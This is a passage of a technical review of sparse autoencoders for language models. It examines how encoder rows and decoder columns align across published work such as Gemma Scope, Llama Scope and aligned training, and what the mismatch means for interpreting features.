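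The encoder–decoder cosine after training can depend more on how the two vectors were initialised than on what they learned. Suppose the encoder row and decoder column have length one, and each keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its own starting direction. The rest of each vector, with length 0.6, is what it has learned. If the two start parallel and learn unrelated directions, their cosine with each other is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. If they start perpendicular and learn exactly the same new direction, it is only 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, even though they have learned the same thing. When the encoder starts as the transpose of the decoder, the final cosine is therefore hard to interpret unless we also know how far both vectors moved.

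How far latents move from their random initialisation depends on the activation function. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) examines transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict an MLP layer's output from its input. In the TopK transcoders, latents that matched no individual neuron in the layer stayed close to their initial directions. In the JumpReLU transcoder, most alive latents turned considerably, including those that matched no neuron.

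In another experiment from the same study, only the encoder started with meaningful directions. Each encoder row began as a combination of one neuron's input weights, with 10% noise, and the decoder began at zero. After training a transcoder for Gemma 3 4B with about 256,000 latents, 92% of encoder rows had a cosine above 0.5 to a neuron, compared with 11% from a random start. The corresponding shares for the decoder were 93% and 12%.

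The decoder had no initial directions, so its final directions must have come from training. This supports the theoretical prediction that a decoder column learns from the inputs that activate its encoder row. However, the experiment doesn't test whether the encoder and decoder vectors become parallel, because a transcoder's encoder takes one set of activations as input and its decoder outputs another. A neuron's input weights should be paired with the same neuron's output weights, which can point in a different direction.

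### The missing training curves

No published experiment appears to track the encoder–decoder cosine of individual SAE latents throughout training when the encoder and decoder are initialised independently. Jedryszek and Crook's MNIST distributions are only from the end of training.

Im and colleagues, who made the closest measurements over time, also tracked the symmetry of the product W_dec W_enc while training their non-sparse autoencoders on MNIST. The product became increasingly symmetric, more so with sigmoid units than with ReLU. Their theoretical argument assumes a penalty for sensitivity to small changes in the input, but with that penalty the derivative of the ReLU autoencoders' reconstruction was 95.2% symmetric, slightly less than without it.

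These curves suggest that training brings the two matrices closer in some respect, but their product can be symmetric without each latent's encoder and decoder directions being parallel. One could test for convergence directly by training otherwise identical SAEs, some with independently initialised matrices and others with one matrix initialised as the transpose of the other, and recording the cosine between the two directions of every firing latent at regular intervals. These runs would be repeated with and without a weight penalty. If the two sets of cosines approached the same distribution, training would have erased the effect of initialisation on them, whereas a remaining gap would mean that the final cosine depends partly on initialisation. The experiment should need little compute, since Brzozowski and Chung report about 13 minutes per SAE on a single GPU for their standard runs.

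### Fixing the alignment score at one

Brzozowski and Chung took a different approach by building part of the agreement into the SAE. They had found that alignment scores in published SAEs form two groups, one near 1 and one near 0, and suspected that the low-scoring latents were artefacts. Their method, aligned training, gives every latent a score of exactly 1. For each latent it works as follows:

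1. Store the decoder column v and a second vector a with the same number of entries. Both are trainable.
2. Compute α = (1 − a·v) / ‖v‖².
3. Use e = a + αv as the encoder row.

The score is then e·v = a·v + α‖v‖² = a·v + 1 − a·v = 1 for any a and v. Step 3 moves a along v until it reaches the plane of vectors whose dot product with v is 1. Gradient descent updates a and v, and the encoder row is computed from them.

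For example, let v = (1, 0) and a = (0.3, 2). Then α = 0.7 and e = (1, 2). This is the encoder row from the first worked example, which has a score of 1 but a cosine of only 0.45 with its decoder column. In general, if a⊥ is the part of a perpendicular to v, the encoder row is v/‖v‖² + a⊥ and its cosine with v is

cos = 1 / √(1 + ‖v‖²‖a⊥‖²).

The cosine is always positive, so aligned training keeps each encoder row less than 90° from its decoder column. The cosine can still be arbitrarily close to zero if a⊥ is long. The constraint removes one degree of freedom per latent, which leaves each encoder row in Gemma 2 2B with 2,303 of its 2,304, although Brzozowski and Chung write that it removes the encoder's freedom to rotate relative to the decoder.

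The choice of 1 comes from their toy model with a single training point and no biases. With an encoder bias b and an activation x = sv, perfect reconstruction requires s(e·v) + b = s, so the score must be 1 − b/s, which is 1.5 for b = −0.5 and s = 1. A negative bias therefore requires a score above 1, as in the earlier example of two features that never occur together. The constraint rules out such solutions even when they reconstruct the inputs exactly, although a tilted encoder row with a score of 1 may reconstruct the same inputs.

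Brzozowski and Chung tested aligned training on layer 8 of Pythia-160M and layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, using SAEs with about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents. They trained on 50 million tokens and compared SAEs at matched L0. Aligned training improved the reconstruction of ReLU SAEs on both models at all three sizes. It also helped TopK and BatchTopK SAEs with 65,000 latents on Gemma, in what they call the low-sparsity regime. With 500 million training tokens on Gemma, aligned SAEs reconstructed better than the paper's baseline and SAEBench's published SAEs.

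The reduction in dead latents was larger. About 20% of latents were dead in standard ReLU SAEs of the smallest size, and almost none with aligned training. Aligned training also helped when combined with p-annealing, which gradually replaces the L1 penalty with one closer to counting active latents. With p-annealing alone, about 27% of latents were dead, and adding the constraint reduced this to near zero. Reconstruction improved at most sparsity levels, but at the highest levels p-annealing alone preserved slightly more of the language model's predictive performance.

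Some of these gains may come from the initialisation. If a and v start from PyTorch's default random draws, with 768 dimensions and 4,096 latents, step 3 produces an initial cosine of about 0.99, so aligned training begins with an encoder that is almost a rescaled transpose of the decoder. Starting this way is known to reduce dead latents. Brzozowski and Chung do not specify how they initialised either the standard SAEs or a. Training a standard SAE from the same initial encoder and decoder, but without the constraint, would separate the effect of the initialisation from that of the constraint.

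Stronger firing may also account for part of the improvement in ReLU SAEs. If a latent with no bias fires alone on activations sv, where v has length one, then under an L1 penalty of strength λ the best score for an activation of size s is 1 − λ/(2s), which makes the latent fire too weakly. Fixing the score at 1 prevents this shrinkage, whatever the angle between the encoder and decoder vectors. This cannot explain the gains in TopK SAEs, which have no L1 penalty.

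The aligned SAEs also agreed more across seeds throughout training. Brzozowski and Chung measured this by matching each decoder column with its nearest counterpart in a second run, using TopK SAEs with 65,000 latents and k = 20 on Gemma. They argue that the difference is not an artefact of initialisation because it appears early and then widens. The widening supports their argument, but an advantage from initialisation would also appear early. The comparison covers only decoder columns, so it does not establish whether the encoder rows became more reproducible.

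Aligned training did not outperform standard training on every test. In SAEBench's test of spurious correlation removal, a classifier learns to predict something such as a person's profession from data in which profession correlates with gender. Researchers then set the latents that represent gender to zero and measure the classifier's accuracy on balanced data. With 65,000 latents, aligned training scored higher on Pythia at every sparsity level. On Gemma, standard training scored slightly higher up to an L0 of about 110, and aligned training scored higher beyond that, by a widening margin. A higher L0 means that more latents fire, so the benefit grew as the SAE became less selective. Brzozowski and Chung interpret the result the opposite way, as a benefit that grows when the SAE has to be more selective.

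Their comparison with tied weights bears more directly on whether the two vectors should be parallel. Tying sets every cosine to 1, but the score can still vary because it equals ‖v‖² when e = v, and their SAEs do not fix the column lengths. Aligned training instead fixes the score and lets the angle vary within 90°. As noted earlier, tying worsened reconstruction, whereas aligned training improved it at the same size of 16,384 latents. Optimisation difficulties could explain the tied SAEs' worse reconstruction, but we would also expect this result if good encoder rows on real activations have to tilt away from their decoder columns.

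## Measurements on trained sparse autoencoders

In public SAEs for language models, a latent's encoder row and decoder column usually point in related but clearly different directions. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* reports the most recent figures for two large public collections. In the Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 9B, the mean cosine similarity between encoder and decoder is about 0.8 (37°) in most layers, but only about 0.55 (57°) in the early layers. In the Llama Scope SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, the mean is well below the Gemma values at every depth.

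When Bricken and colleagues left the two matrices untied in 2023, they noted that the encoder their SAE had learned was not the decoder's transpose. Later that year, Nanda's *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic’s Dictionary Learning Paper* reported a median cosine of 0.5 between encoder and decoder directions. O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, found a mean of 0.57 for text embeddings, vectors that each represent a whole document. Brzozowski and Chung measured the alignment score instead of the cosine.

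| Activations | SAE | Initialisation | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, residual stream | Gemma Scope, JumpReLU, 16,384 latents | Probably transposed | Mean cosine about 0.8, about 0.55 in early layers | *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama Scope, 32,768 latents | Unclear | Mean cosine well below Gemma's at every depth | *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* |
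| Embeddings of computer science abstracts | TopK, k = 64, 9,216 latents | Transposed | Mean cosine 0.57 | O'Neill and colleagues |
| One-layer language model, MLP | L1 penalty, 16,384 latents | Probably independent | Median cosine 0.5, leaving out very rare latents | Nanda |
| One-layer language model, MLP | L1 penalty | Independent, but revived latents restarted parallel | Scores near 1 for frequent latents, spread around 0 for rare ones | Bricken and colleagues |
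| Pythia-70M, layer 3 | Public SAE | Unclear | Scores in two groups, near 0 and near 1 | Brzozowski and Chung |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, layer 25 | Public SAE | Unclear | Scores in two groups, near 0 and near 1 | Brzozowski and Chung |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | SAEBench, TopK, 4,096 latents | Probably transposed | Scores in two groups, near 0 and near 1 | Brzozowski and Chung |

### Rising from zero or falling from one

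O'Neill and colleagues initialized every encoder row parallel to its decoder column, so their mean cosine similarity of 0.57 measures how far training moved the two apart. No latents were dead at the end of training, so the mean was not raised by dead latents that had stayed at their initial cosine of 1.

Nanda does not state how the encoder and decoder matrices were initialised. They were probably drawn independently, because the post replicates a recipe that did this and predates Anthropic's switch to transposed initialisation in 2024. Nanda also revived rarely firing latents by drawing new weights, whereas Bricken and colleagues had restarted theirs with parallel encoder and decoder vectors. If the draws were independent, training raised the median cosine from about zero to 0.5, which would be better evidence of convergence in a language-model SAE than any other value in the table.

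A median of 0.5 is far above chance. The SAE's input was the activations of 2,048 MLP neurons, and two random directions in that many dimensions have a mean absolute cosine of 0.018. A commenter on the post found that the decoder columns of frequently firing latents overlapped more than random directions would. The variance of their pairwise cosines was 0.002, four times the random value and about what random directions in 500 dimensions would give. If the encoder rows overlap to the same degree, the chance level rises only to about 0.036.

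But the convergence is partial. At a cosine of 0.5, only a quarter of the encoder row's squared length lies along the decoder column. The median also excludes the latents that fired on fewer than one input in 10,000, about 60% of the total.

One average fell from 1 to 0.57 and the other probably rose from 0 to 0.5. Training may bring the encoder and decoder to roughly the same angle from either starting point, but the similar final values may also be a coincidence, because the two SAEs differ in their data, activation function and size.

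*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* does not give the initialisation for Gemma Scope. The collection dates from 2024, when transposed initialisation was becoming the usual choice. If Gemma Scope used it, each feature's encoder and decoder vectors started with a cosine of 1, and part of the final mean of 0.8 could be left over from that start. The two vectors would still end with a cosine of about 0.8 if each kept a cosine of 0.89 with their shared starting direction and moved away from it in unrelated directions. The lower value in the early layers is easier to interpret, because under a transposed start training must have turned the vectors much further apart there.

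### Why layers and models differ

*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* compares Gemma Scope and Llama Scope to find out whether the encoder and decoder carry separate information, but it does not test why the cosines differ between the two collections. The collections differ in language model, training recipe and dictionary size, so comparing them cannot identify the cause.

Comparing the layers of Gemma Scope is more informative because all of these SAEs have 16,384 latents and use JumpReLU, so neither dictionary size nor activation function can by itself explain why the mean falls from 0.8 to 0.55 in the early layers. The sparsity level may vary somewhat between layers, but the most plausible remaining cause is the activations themselves. The covariance formula implies that a good encoder row tilts more when the activations vary very unevenly or when features overlap more.

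Some indirect evidence suggests that early layers are different. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied the latents that fire on more than a tenth of all tokens in Gemma Scope's SAEs for the smaller Gemma 2 2B. The directions of these latents span nearly the same subspace in layers 0 to 4, and a different one in layers 10 to 22. So the dominant directions change with depth, but this does not show that they cause more tilt in the early layers. If uneven variance is the reason early layers differ, multiplying each encoder row by its layer's covariance matrix should raise the cosine most in those layers.

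The activation function may still matter across different kinds of SAE. In the two-feature examples, TopK and JumpReLU encoders could sometimes recover features exactly with rows parallel to the decoder, while a ReLU encoder had to tilt. The published values loosely fit this pattern: 0.5 for the SAE trained with an L1 penalty on MLP activations, 0.57 for the TopK SAE trained on text embeddings, and 0.8 for the JumpReLU SAEs trained on the residual stream. But Cunningham and colleagues had found that tying the weights did some harm on MLP activations and none on the residual stream, so differences in the activations the SAEs were trained on could produce the same ordering.

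Dictionary size could contribute to the gap between Gemma and Llama. The Llama Scope SAEs have twice as many latents, and a larger dictionary tends to split one general feature into several specific ones. These have more similar directions, so their encoder rows are more likely to tilt away from the decoder directions. A larger dictionary also makes absorption more likely, which lowered the cosine to 0.71 in the synthetic example. Comparing SAEs of several widths on the same layer of the same model would isolate the effect of dictionary size.

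The models also differ in that Gemma 2 uses the same matrix to turn input tokens into vectors and to score possible next tokens, while Llama 3.1 8B has a separate matrix for each. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Llama's encoder rows pick out coherent groups of input tokens mostly in the first third of the model, and its decoder columns favour coherent groups of output tokens mostly in the later layers. In Gemma, the encoder and decoder have similar profiles across depth.

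This contrast does not show that separate vocabulary matrices make the encoder and decoder directions differ more. In Llama, a latent's encoder row and decoder column could match different tokens even if they were identical, because one is compared with the input matrix and the other with the output matrix. The SAE's loss depends only on the activations at its own layer, so separate vocabulary matrices can affect the cosine between encoder and decoder only by changing the statistics of those activations.

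### Overlap between latents

O'Neill and colleagues looked for the effect of overlap directly by comparing each latent's encoder–decoder cosine in the embedding SAE with its highest cosine to any other latent. Latents with closer neighbours had slightly lower encoder–decoder cosines. Theory also predicts lower cosines for these latents.

A single close neighbour cannot easily account for the size of the mismatch. If a latent has a cosine of 0.5 with its nearest neighbour, the sin θ rule gives an encoder–decoder cosine of 0.87. For the encoder–decoder cosine to fall to 0.57, the cosine with the neighbour would have to be 0.82.

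Many small overlaps can have the same effect as one large one. Suppose an encoder row has to ignore several neighbours that are perpendicular to one another and have cosines c₁, c₂ and so on with its decoder column v. The row must then be parallel to the part of v that is perpendicular to all of them, and its cosine with v is

√(1 − c₁² − c₂² − …).

With 68 neighbours at a cosine of only 0.1 each, this gives 0.57. The distance to the nearest neighbour is a poor predictor of this total, which may explain the slight correlation.

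In a TopK SAE like this one, a close neighbour may also require no tilt if the two features never occur together. O'Neill and colleagues did not separate neighbours that fire together from those that do not. If interference causes the tilt, the correlation should be stronger among neighbours that fire together.

*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) measured the cosine between each decoder column and its nearest neighbour in Gemma Scope SAEs for layer 12 of the language model Gemma 2 2B. The cosines were well above those for random vectors, but few were extremely high. In some SAEs, between 10 and 100 latents had a neighbour with a cosine above 0.97. The sin θ rule gives these latents an encoder–decoder cosine below about 0.24. They are too few to lower the mean encoder–decoder cosine much in an SAE with many thousands of latents, so any reduction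 due to overlap must come mostly from moderate overlaps.

*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) argues that encoder directions cannot reliably match meaningful features. It describes each encoder row as a classifier that picks out the small region of activation space where its latent fires. This is a reason to expect some tilt, because the best boundary between two groups of activations depends on both groups. But a classifier can still be parallel to the feature it detects when interference is low or spread evenly, and Gemma Scope's mean of 0.8 suggests that many encoder rows stay fairly close to their decoder columns.

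### Two groups of alignment scores

The averages hide differences between the latents of a single SAE. Brzozowski and Chung plotted the alignment scores of three public SAEs, for Pythia-70M, Llama 3 8B Instruct and Gemma 2 2B. In each, the scores formed two groups, one near 1 and one near 0. Brzozowski had already described two groups in a 2025 workshop paper, *Bimodality of Sparse Autoencoder Features is Still There and Can Be Fixed*. Brzozowski and Chung write that the pattern holds across all modern SAE architectures, but three examples are too few to establish this.

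To test whether low-scoring latents are artefacts of training, they used separate ReLU SAEs for MLP activations in layer 2 of a Pythia model. For each latent, they recorded the highest cosine with any latent in a larger SAE, as a measure of how closely the larger SAE rediscovered it. The alignment score had a correlation of 0.65 with this measure and 0.32 with interpretability, as rated by the language model Gemma 3 27B. In a linear fit, the alignment score therefore accounts for about 42% of the variation in rediscovery and 10% in interpretability.

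The correlation with rediscovery may reflect little more than the difference between latents that learned something and latents that did not. If latents in one group have low scores and are never rediscovered, while those in the other have high scores and usually are, the correlation will be high even if the score does not predict rediscovery within either group. Brzozowski and Chung do not report correlations within the groups.

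An earlier result makes this explanation more likely. Huben (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoder features are bimodal*, compared SAEs of different sizes trained on the MLP activations of a very small transformer. For each latent in a 1,024-latent SAE, Huben found the highest cosine similarity with any latent in an 8,192-latent SAE. The distribution of these similarities had one peak near 1 and another near 0.3, and the lower peak was almost identical to the one that random vectors produce. Over 90% of the latents in the smallest SAE, which had 256, were rediscovered, compared with under 25% of those in the SAE with 4,096. The number of rediscovered latents rose with SAE size, but the number of unmatched ones rose faster.

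Huben suggested that the unmatched latents might be dead, respond to noise, or be meaningful latents that the larger SAE had missed, but had no evidence to choose between these explanations. The measurement compares two SAEs, so it does not show that the unmatched latents had misaligned encoders and decoders. The correlation of 0.65 links being unmatched to misalignment, but it comes from a different set of SAEs.

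*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) matched Gemma Scope latents with those of SAEs trained on text from a single domain, once by encoder row and once by decoder column. Most latents with a close decoder match also had a close encoder match. For a smaller group, the encoder row and decoder column matched different latents in the other SAE. These results don't measure the angle between a latent's own encoder and decoder directions.

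An alignment score near 1 does not necessarily mean a small angle, as the one-latent toy model also shows. In the commenter's plot for an SAE that Nanda had released, frequently firing latents had scores close to 1, although Nanda reports a median cosine of only 0.5 for such latents. Both can be true if the encoder rows are about twice as long as they would need to be to score 1 when parallel to the decoder columns. For example, if a decoder column has length 1, an encoder row of length 2 at an angle of 60° to it has a score of exactly 1.

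Nanda's cosines also had two peaks, a large one near 0.5 and another near 0.75, and Nanda could not explain them. They do not correspond to Brzozowski and Chung's two groups, because Nanda had already removed the rarely firing latents, and both peaks lie among latents whose scores are probably near 1.

### How much rare and dead latents explain

In at least two SAEs, scores varied with how often latents fired. According to the commenter on Nanda's post, Bricken and colleagues' plot showed frequent latents with scores tightly packed around 1 and very rare latents with scores spread widely and almost evenly on both sides of 0. The released SAE from Nanda's replication showed nearly the same pattern.

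The encoder rows of the rare latents in Nanda's SAE nearly all pointed in the same direction, with 97.5% having a cosine above 0.95 with the group's average, while their decoder columns pointed in many different directions. The average encoder direction was almost the same in a second SAE with a different random seed, with a cosine of 0.96 between the two. If many latents share one encoder direction but have scattered decoder columns, most of their encoder–decoder cosines must be low. With all of these latents removed, the SAE still preserved 91% of the language model's performance, down from 92%.

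*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* argues in part that sparsity removes duplicate encoder rows. If two latents always fire together at the same strength, replacing them with one latent whose decoder column is the sum of theirs lowers the sparsity penalty. The shared direction is a problem for this argument, because about 60% of Nanda's latents kept nearly the same encoder direction. Their biases and the lengths of their encoder rows could differ, so they did not always fire together. They also fired so rarely that merging them would have lowered the penalty very little.

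The commenter proposed that these latents were dying. When a useless latent fires, the L1 penalty dominates the gradient of its encoder row and pushes the row towards the direction that makes firing rarest, which is the same for every such latent. Meanwhile, the reconstruction error moves the decoder column so that it harms the reconstruction less, and nothing aligns the two vectors. This fits the gradient equations, in which the L1 penalty acts on the encoder row but not the decoder column.

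Nanda found the idea persuasive, but one observation in the post counts against it. Under the hypothesis, the latents should fire ever more rarely as training continues, but they began to fire more often after about 1.6 billion of the 2 billion training tokens. Nanda also trained an SAE whose weights had to stay perpendicular to the shared direction, and its rare latents clustered around a new direction. This is consistent with the commenter's account, since more than one direction could make a latent almost never fire.

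TopK SAEs have no L1 penalty, so their low scores need a different explanation. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) suggests that a decoder column can converge to the correct feature direction while its encoder row almost never places the latent among the k largest activations for that feature. This can only be part of the explanation, because the reconstruction error does not train the decoder column of an inactive latent. Unless an auxiliary loss trained the column, the latent must have been selected earlier in training or on other inputs, or its column must have started close to that direction.

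Latents that were dead from the start keep their initial scores, so they fall in the low group after independent initialisation but in the high group after transposed initialisation with unit-length decoder columns. The Gemma 2 2B SAE in Brzozowski and Chung's comparison comes from SAEBench, whose defaults include transposed initialisation. If this SAE used that default with unit-length columns, the latents in its low group must have moved there during training, because their encoder rows either turned away from the decoder columns or shrank.

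The available numbers do not show how much of the low group consists of dead latents. Brzozowski and Chung's figure of about 20% comes from their smallest ReLU SAEs, not from those in the histograms, and they do not give the size of the low group. Replotting the scores for only the latents that fire on more than, say, one input in 10,000 would settle this for any public SAE. If the low group disappeared, the split would mostly be between used and unused latents.

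However, the average cosine can be low even without dead latents. The mean of 0.57 for text embeddings comes from an SAE that has none, and Nanda's median of 0.5 excludes the rare latents. The group of cosines near 0 and the moderate angles among working latents therefore probably have different causes.

### Dense latents in opposite pairs

At the other extreme, some latents fire on more than 10% of tokens. Sun and colleagues call these latents dense and found that they tend to come in antipodal pairs. The two latents in a pair have nearly opposite encoder rows and nearly opposite decoder columns, so together they cover one axis, with one latent for each sign.

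Suppose a language model uses the direction u for a quantity that can be positive or negative. An SAE needs two latents to represent this quantity because firing strengths cannot be negative. One latent has u as both its encoder row and its decoder column, and the other has −u for both. On the activation 3u, only the first latent fires, and it adds 3u. On −2u, only the second fires, with strength 2, and it adds 2 × (−u) = −2u.

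To find such pairs, Sun and colleagues give each latent i an antipodality score,

sᵢ = max over j ≠ i of cos(eᵢ, eⱼ) · cos(vᵢ, vⱼ).

For an exact antipodal pair, both cosines are −1 and the score is 1. Two identical latents would also score 1, but Sun and colleagues checked the cosines separately and found that scores approached 1 only when both were close to −1. Most dense latents, especially those that fire on more than 30% of tokens, scored above 0.9, which requires both cosines to exceed 0.9 in absolute value. The pattern appeared in JumpReLU and TopK SAEs, in GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B, and at several layers.

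These pairs seem to reflect the activations rather than a fault in training. Sun and colleagues removed the subspace spanned by the dense latents from the activations of layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, then trained a new SAE on what was left. It learned almost no dense latents. Removing the subspace spanned by the same number of ordinary latents did not have this effect. Some of the pairs have a recognisable meaning. In layer 2, for example, one latent fires on words that carry much of the content, and its opposite fires on proper nouns and function words such as "the" and "in".

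The antipodality score does not depend on the angle between a latent's own encoder row and decoder column. If one latent has encoder row (1, 2) and decoder column (1, 0), and the other has encoder row (−1, −2) and decoder column (−1, 0), the pair gets the maximum score of 1, but each latent has an encoder–decoder cosine of only 0.45.

Without biases, the combined output of an exact antipodal pair is (e·x)v for every activation x, the same as that of a single latent without a ReLU. The covariance formula for linear readouts should therefore apply more closely to dense antipodal pairs than to latents that rarely fire. The formula predicts that the encoder and decoder vectors are parallel when the decoder vector lies along a principal component of the activations. Sun and colleagues found that one antipodal pair consistently reconstructs most of the first principal component, with a cosine above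 0.75 to it. If the formula holds, that pair should have a higher encoder–decoder cosine than dense pairs that don't lie close to any one component. Anyone can check this with the public Gemma Scope weights.

Antipodal pairs can also make comparisons between SAEs misleading if the sign of the cosine is ignored. The decoder match in Jedryszek and Crook's MNIST table uses the absolute cosine, so a latent would count as found even if the other SAE had learned only its opposite. *AbsTopK* (2025) avoids the need for pairs by keeping both positive and negative activations, so one latent can represent both ends of an axis. In tests on four language models, this improved reconstruction and let single latents represent contrasting concepts.

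## What agreement or disagreement means for reading a feature

Suppose a published SAE has a latent labelled "words starting with S" whose encoder row and decoder column are 50° apart. Anyone who wants to find or change this concept in a model has to choose between the two vectors, which give different results. Some researchers take the decoder column to be the feature, others suspect that a latent with this mismatch has not captured a feature properly, and others treat the two vectors as a pair with different functions.

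### The decoder as the concept

In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang call the mismatch "natural and benign". Across more than 600 SAEs, they found median encoder–decoder angles between 24° and 50°, depending on the family. They regard the decoder column as the concept because it is what the latent writes into the residual stream, while the encoder row only controls when the latent fires. Nanda argued similarly in 2023 that the encoder learns the direction that detects a feature with the least interference, while the decoder approximates the feature's true direction regardless of interference. This is the distinction between a filter and a pattern, and it means that even a perfect SAE could have large angles.

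Zhang and Wang also argue from sparsity that encoder rows cannot reliably align with concepts. Transformer activations cluster around a mean direction, so Zhang and Wang expect a latent to fire on nearly every input if its encoder row lies within about 40° of that mean. Encoder rows therefore end up almost perpendicular to the mean, with median angles of 88° to 93°.

Being perpendicular to the mean cannot explain why an encoder row differs from its decoder column, because the decoder columns are also nearly perpendicular to the mean, at 90° to 94°. This constraint also fixes only one dimension out of hundreds or thousands. A latent could be sparse without it, since a sufficiently negative bias could keep the latent sparse even if its encoder row pointed towards the mean.

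The comparison of explanations is better evidence that decoder columns carry meaning. Latents with more similar decoder columns also had more similar written explanations, though the rank correlation was moderate (0.42). We would need the same calculation for encoder rows to tell whether the encoder row or the decoder column is the better guide to a latent's meaning.

Zhang and Wang also describe a failure they call feature sharding, in which several latents write nearly the same direction but fire in different contexts. Their example comes from a TopK SAE with 65,536 latents for Pythia-160M. One latent fires on "the", and another on possessives such as "whose". The two latents' decoder columns have a cosine of 0.74, but their encoder rows have a cosine of only 0.21. In a sample of text, the first fired 316 times and the second 57 times, but they fired together only seven times.

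One experiment compared the two latents' effects by adding each decoder column, scaled to the same length, to the residual stream in 18 prompts where neither latent was active. Both additions made the word "aim" more likely as the next token, by similar amounts, and their overall effects had a cosine of 0.94. The latents would count as two concepts if labeled by context, but as roughly one if judged by their decoder columns.

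Sharding depends on the mismatch between encoder and decoder directions that Zhang and Wang call benign. If every encoder row pointed in the same direction as its decoder column, the angle between two latents' rows would equal the angle between their columns. In the example, the rows are 78° apart and the columns are 42° apart, so the two latents' encoder–decoder angles must add up to at least 36°.

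### Mismatch as a symptom

The researchers who described absorption see the asymmetry as a possible sign of a degenerate solution that makes the SAE sparser without representing the features correctly. In their toy data, the latent for the parent feature had a perfect decoder column but did not fire when the child feature was present, so checking the decoder column alone would not reveal the fault.

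Absorption and sharding can be hard to tell apart, but Zhang and Wang separate them by where the latents fire. In sharding, two latents with similar decoder columns fire at largely separate positions, which the researchers found in 21.5% of such pairs. In 15.3%, one latent fires mostly within the other's positions, which they describe as compatible with absorption.

However, the fully absorbing pair from the toy data would pass their test for sharding. Its decoder columns, p and p + c, have a cosine of 0.71, just above the cut-off of 0.7. Its encoder rows, p − c and c, have a cosine of −0.71, far below the limit of 0.4. The two latents also never fire together. Some of the 21.5% may therefore be cases of absorption.

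Latents with close neighbours have slightly lower encoder-decoder cosines, which O'Neill and colleagues attribute to the encoder avoiding interference. Absorption would also lower these cosines, because it moves the child latent's decoder column towards the parent's.

In an online exchange about the toy experiments, researchers debated whether untied weights help an SAE or let it exploit the loss. Defenders cited Bricken and colleagues, who found that latents with similar decoder columns have encoder rows offset in a way that prevents crosstalk. They conceded that untied weights are odd, but argued that SAEs for real models are much less sparse without them and that the features found with them are mostly interpretable and useful. Critics replied that sparsity gained through absorption is no benefit. They argued that a correct SAE might be less sparse, since a language model probably tracks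 properties such as "noun" that are present much of the time.

The critics also asked for a case in which an untied SAE finds the correct features and a tied one does not. Nobody offered a specific example, but the earlier pair of co-occurring features 60° apart is one. Untied encoder rows can represent both features exactly, but if tied rows point in the correct directions, each latent fires too strongly when both features are present.

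With two latents and no biases, a tied SAE can reconstruct all these inputs exactly only if its two directions are perpendicular. They could lie 15° outside the two features, one on each side. Each latent would then have an encoder–decoder cosine of 1 but point in the wrong direction, and both would fire even when only one feature was present. Untying can therefore correct for overlap as well as permit absorption, and a low cosine could result from either.

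### Reading and writing

In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng define a latent as a pair of vectors. The encoder row reads from the residual stream and the decoder column writes to it, and either may be interpretable without the other. They tested this idea by comparing both vectors with the model's vocabulary:

1. For reading, they took the dot product of the encoder row with the embedding of every token, the vector the model assigns to that token as input. The highest-scoring tokens should be those that make the latent fire.
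2. For writing, they applied the model's final normalisation to the decoder column and multiplied it by the unembedding matrix, which turns activations into scores for the next token. The highest-scoring tokens are those the latent promotes.
3. They counted a token list as coherent if its top ten tokens had similar spellings and similar embeddings, and if the scores were concentrated on few tokens. The threshold for each criterion was its median at one chosen layer.

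| Model | Coherent input tokens (encoder), mean over layers | Coherent output tokens (decoder), mean over layers | Change with depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 24.7% | 24.0% | Both high at the ends and lower in the middle |
| Gemma 2 9B | 25.2% | 25.6% | Both high at the ends and lower in the middle |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.9% | 20.8% | Encoder high early and negligible after the first third; decoder rises from near zero to over 50% |

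The percentages depend heavily on the thresholds. Raising the thresholds from the median to the 75th percentile reduces Llama's decoder figure from 20.8% to 6.9%. The pattern across layers changes less, especially for the decoder. Judgments from a language model given only the token lists also mostly matched the classification.

Liu and Deng then checked whether the decoder's token lists predict its effects. They set a latent to zero on a text where it fires strongly and measured the change in the score of the latent's top output token. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1, depending on the layer. The median was at most 0.13 for comparison latents, which had decoder columns of similar length but no coherent token list.

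Setting a latent to zero tests only the decoder, as Liu and Deng acknowledge, because it removes what the latent's decoder column adds. The encoder's token lists have no equivalent test. One could test them by giving the model the tokens that an encoder row scores highest and counting how often the latent fires.

The results for Llama are consistent with the encoder and decoder having separate roles, but they could also arise because Llama uses separate matrices for input and output tokens. Comparing encoder rows with output tokens and decoder columns with input tokens would help distinguish these explanations. If decoder columns in Llama's early layers also matched coherent groups of input tokens, the split would reflect the layer's activations more than any difference in role between the encoder and decoder.

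The comparison is cleaner in the Gemma models because they use the same matrix for input and output tokens. Apart from the normalisation step, any difference between the two token lists must come from the difference between the encoder row and the decoder column. Yet the two profiles look alike, so the evidence for separate roles is weakest in the models best suited to testing for them. The percentages could still be similar even if different latents pass on the reading and writing sides.

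A decoder column can also have a specific effect without promoting a recognisable group of tokens, and a label based on tokens would miss that effect. Liu and Deng multiplied decoder columns by the matrices of the next layer's attention heads, which determine how much each token draws on others. In a simulation in which latents attend to one another, 54% of latents in Gemma 2 9B and 10% in Llama gave more than 95% of their attention to ten latents in at least one head. Removing one of these latents changed the real attention pattern more than removing a comparison latent in 93% to 100% of pairs.

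### Labelling, detection and steering

Automated labels usually come from the texts on which a latent fires most strongly, so they describe what the encoder detects, but not necessarily what the decoder column does to the model. For the sharded pair, the labels "definite articles" and "possessives" would accurately describe when the latents fire, but would not show that the latents have similar effects. A fuller label would describe both the inputs that make the latent fire and its effect on the model.

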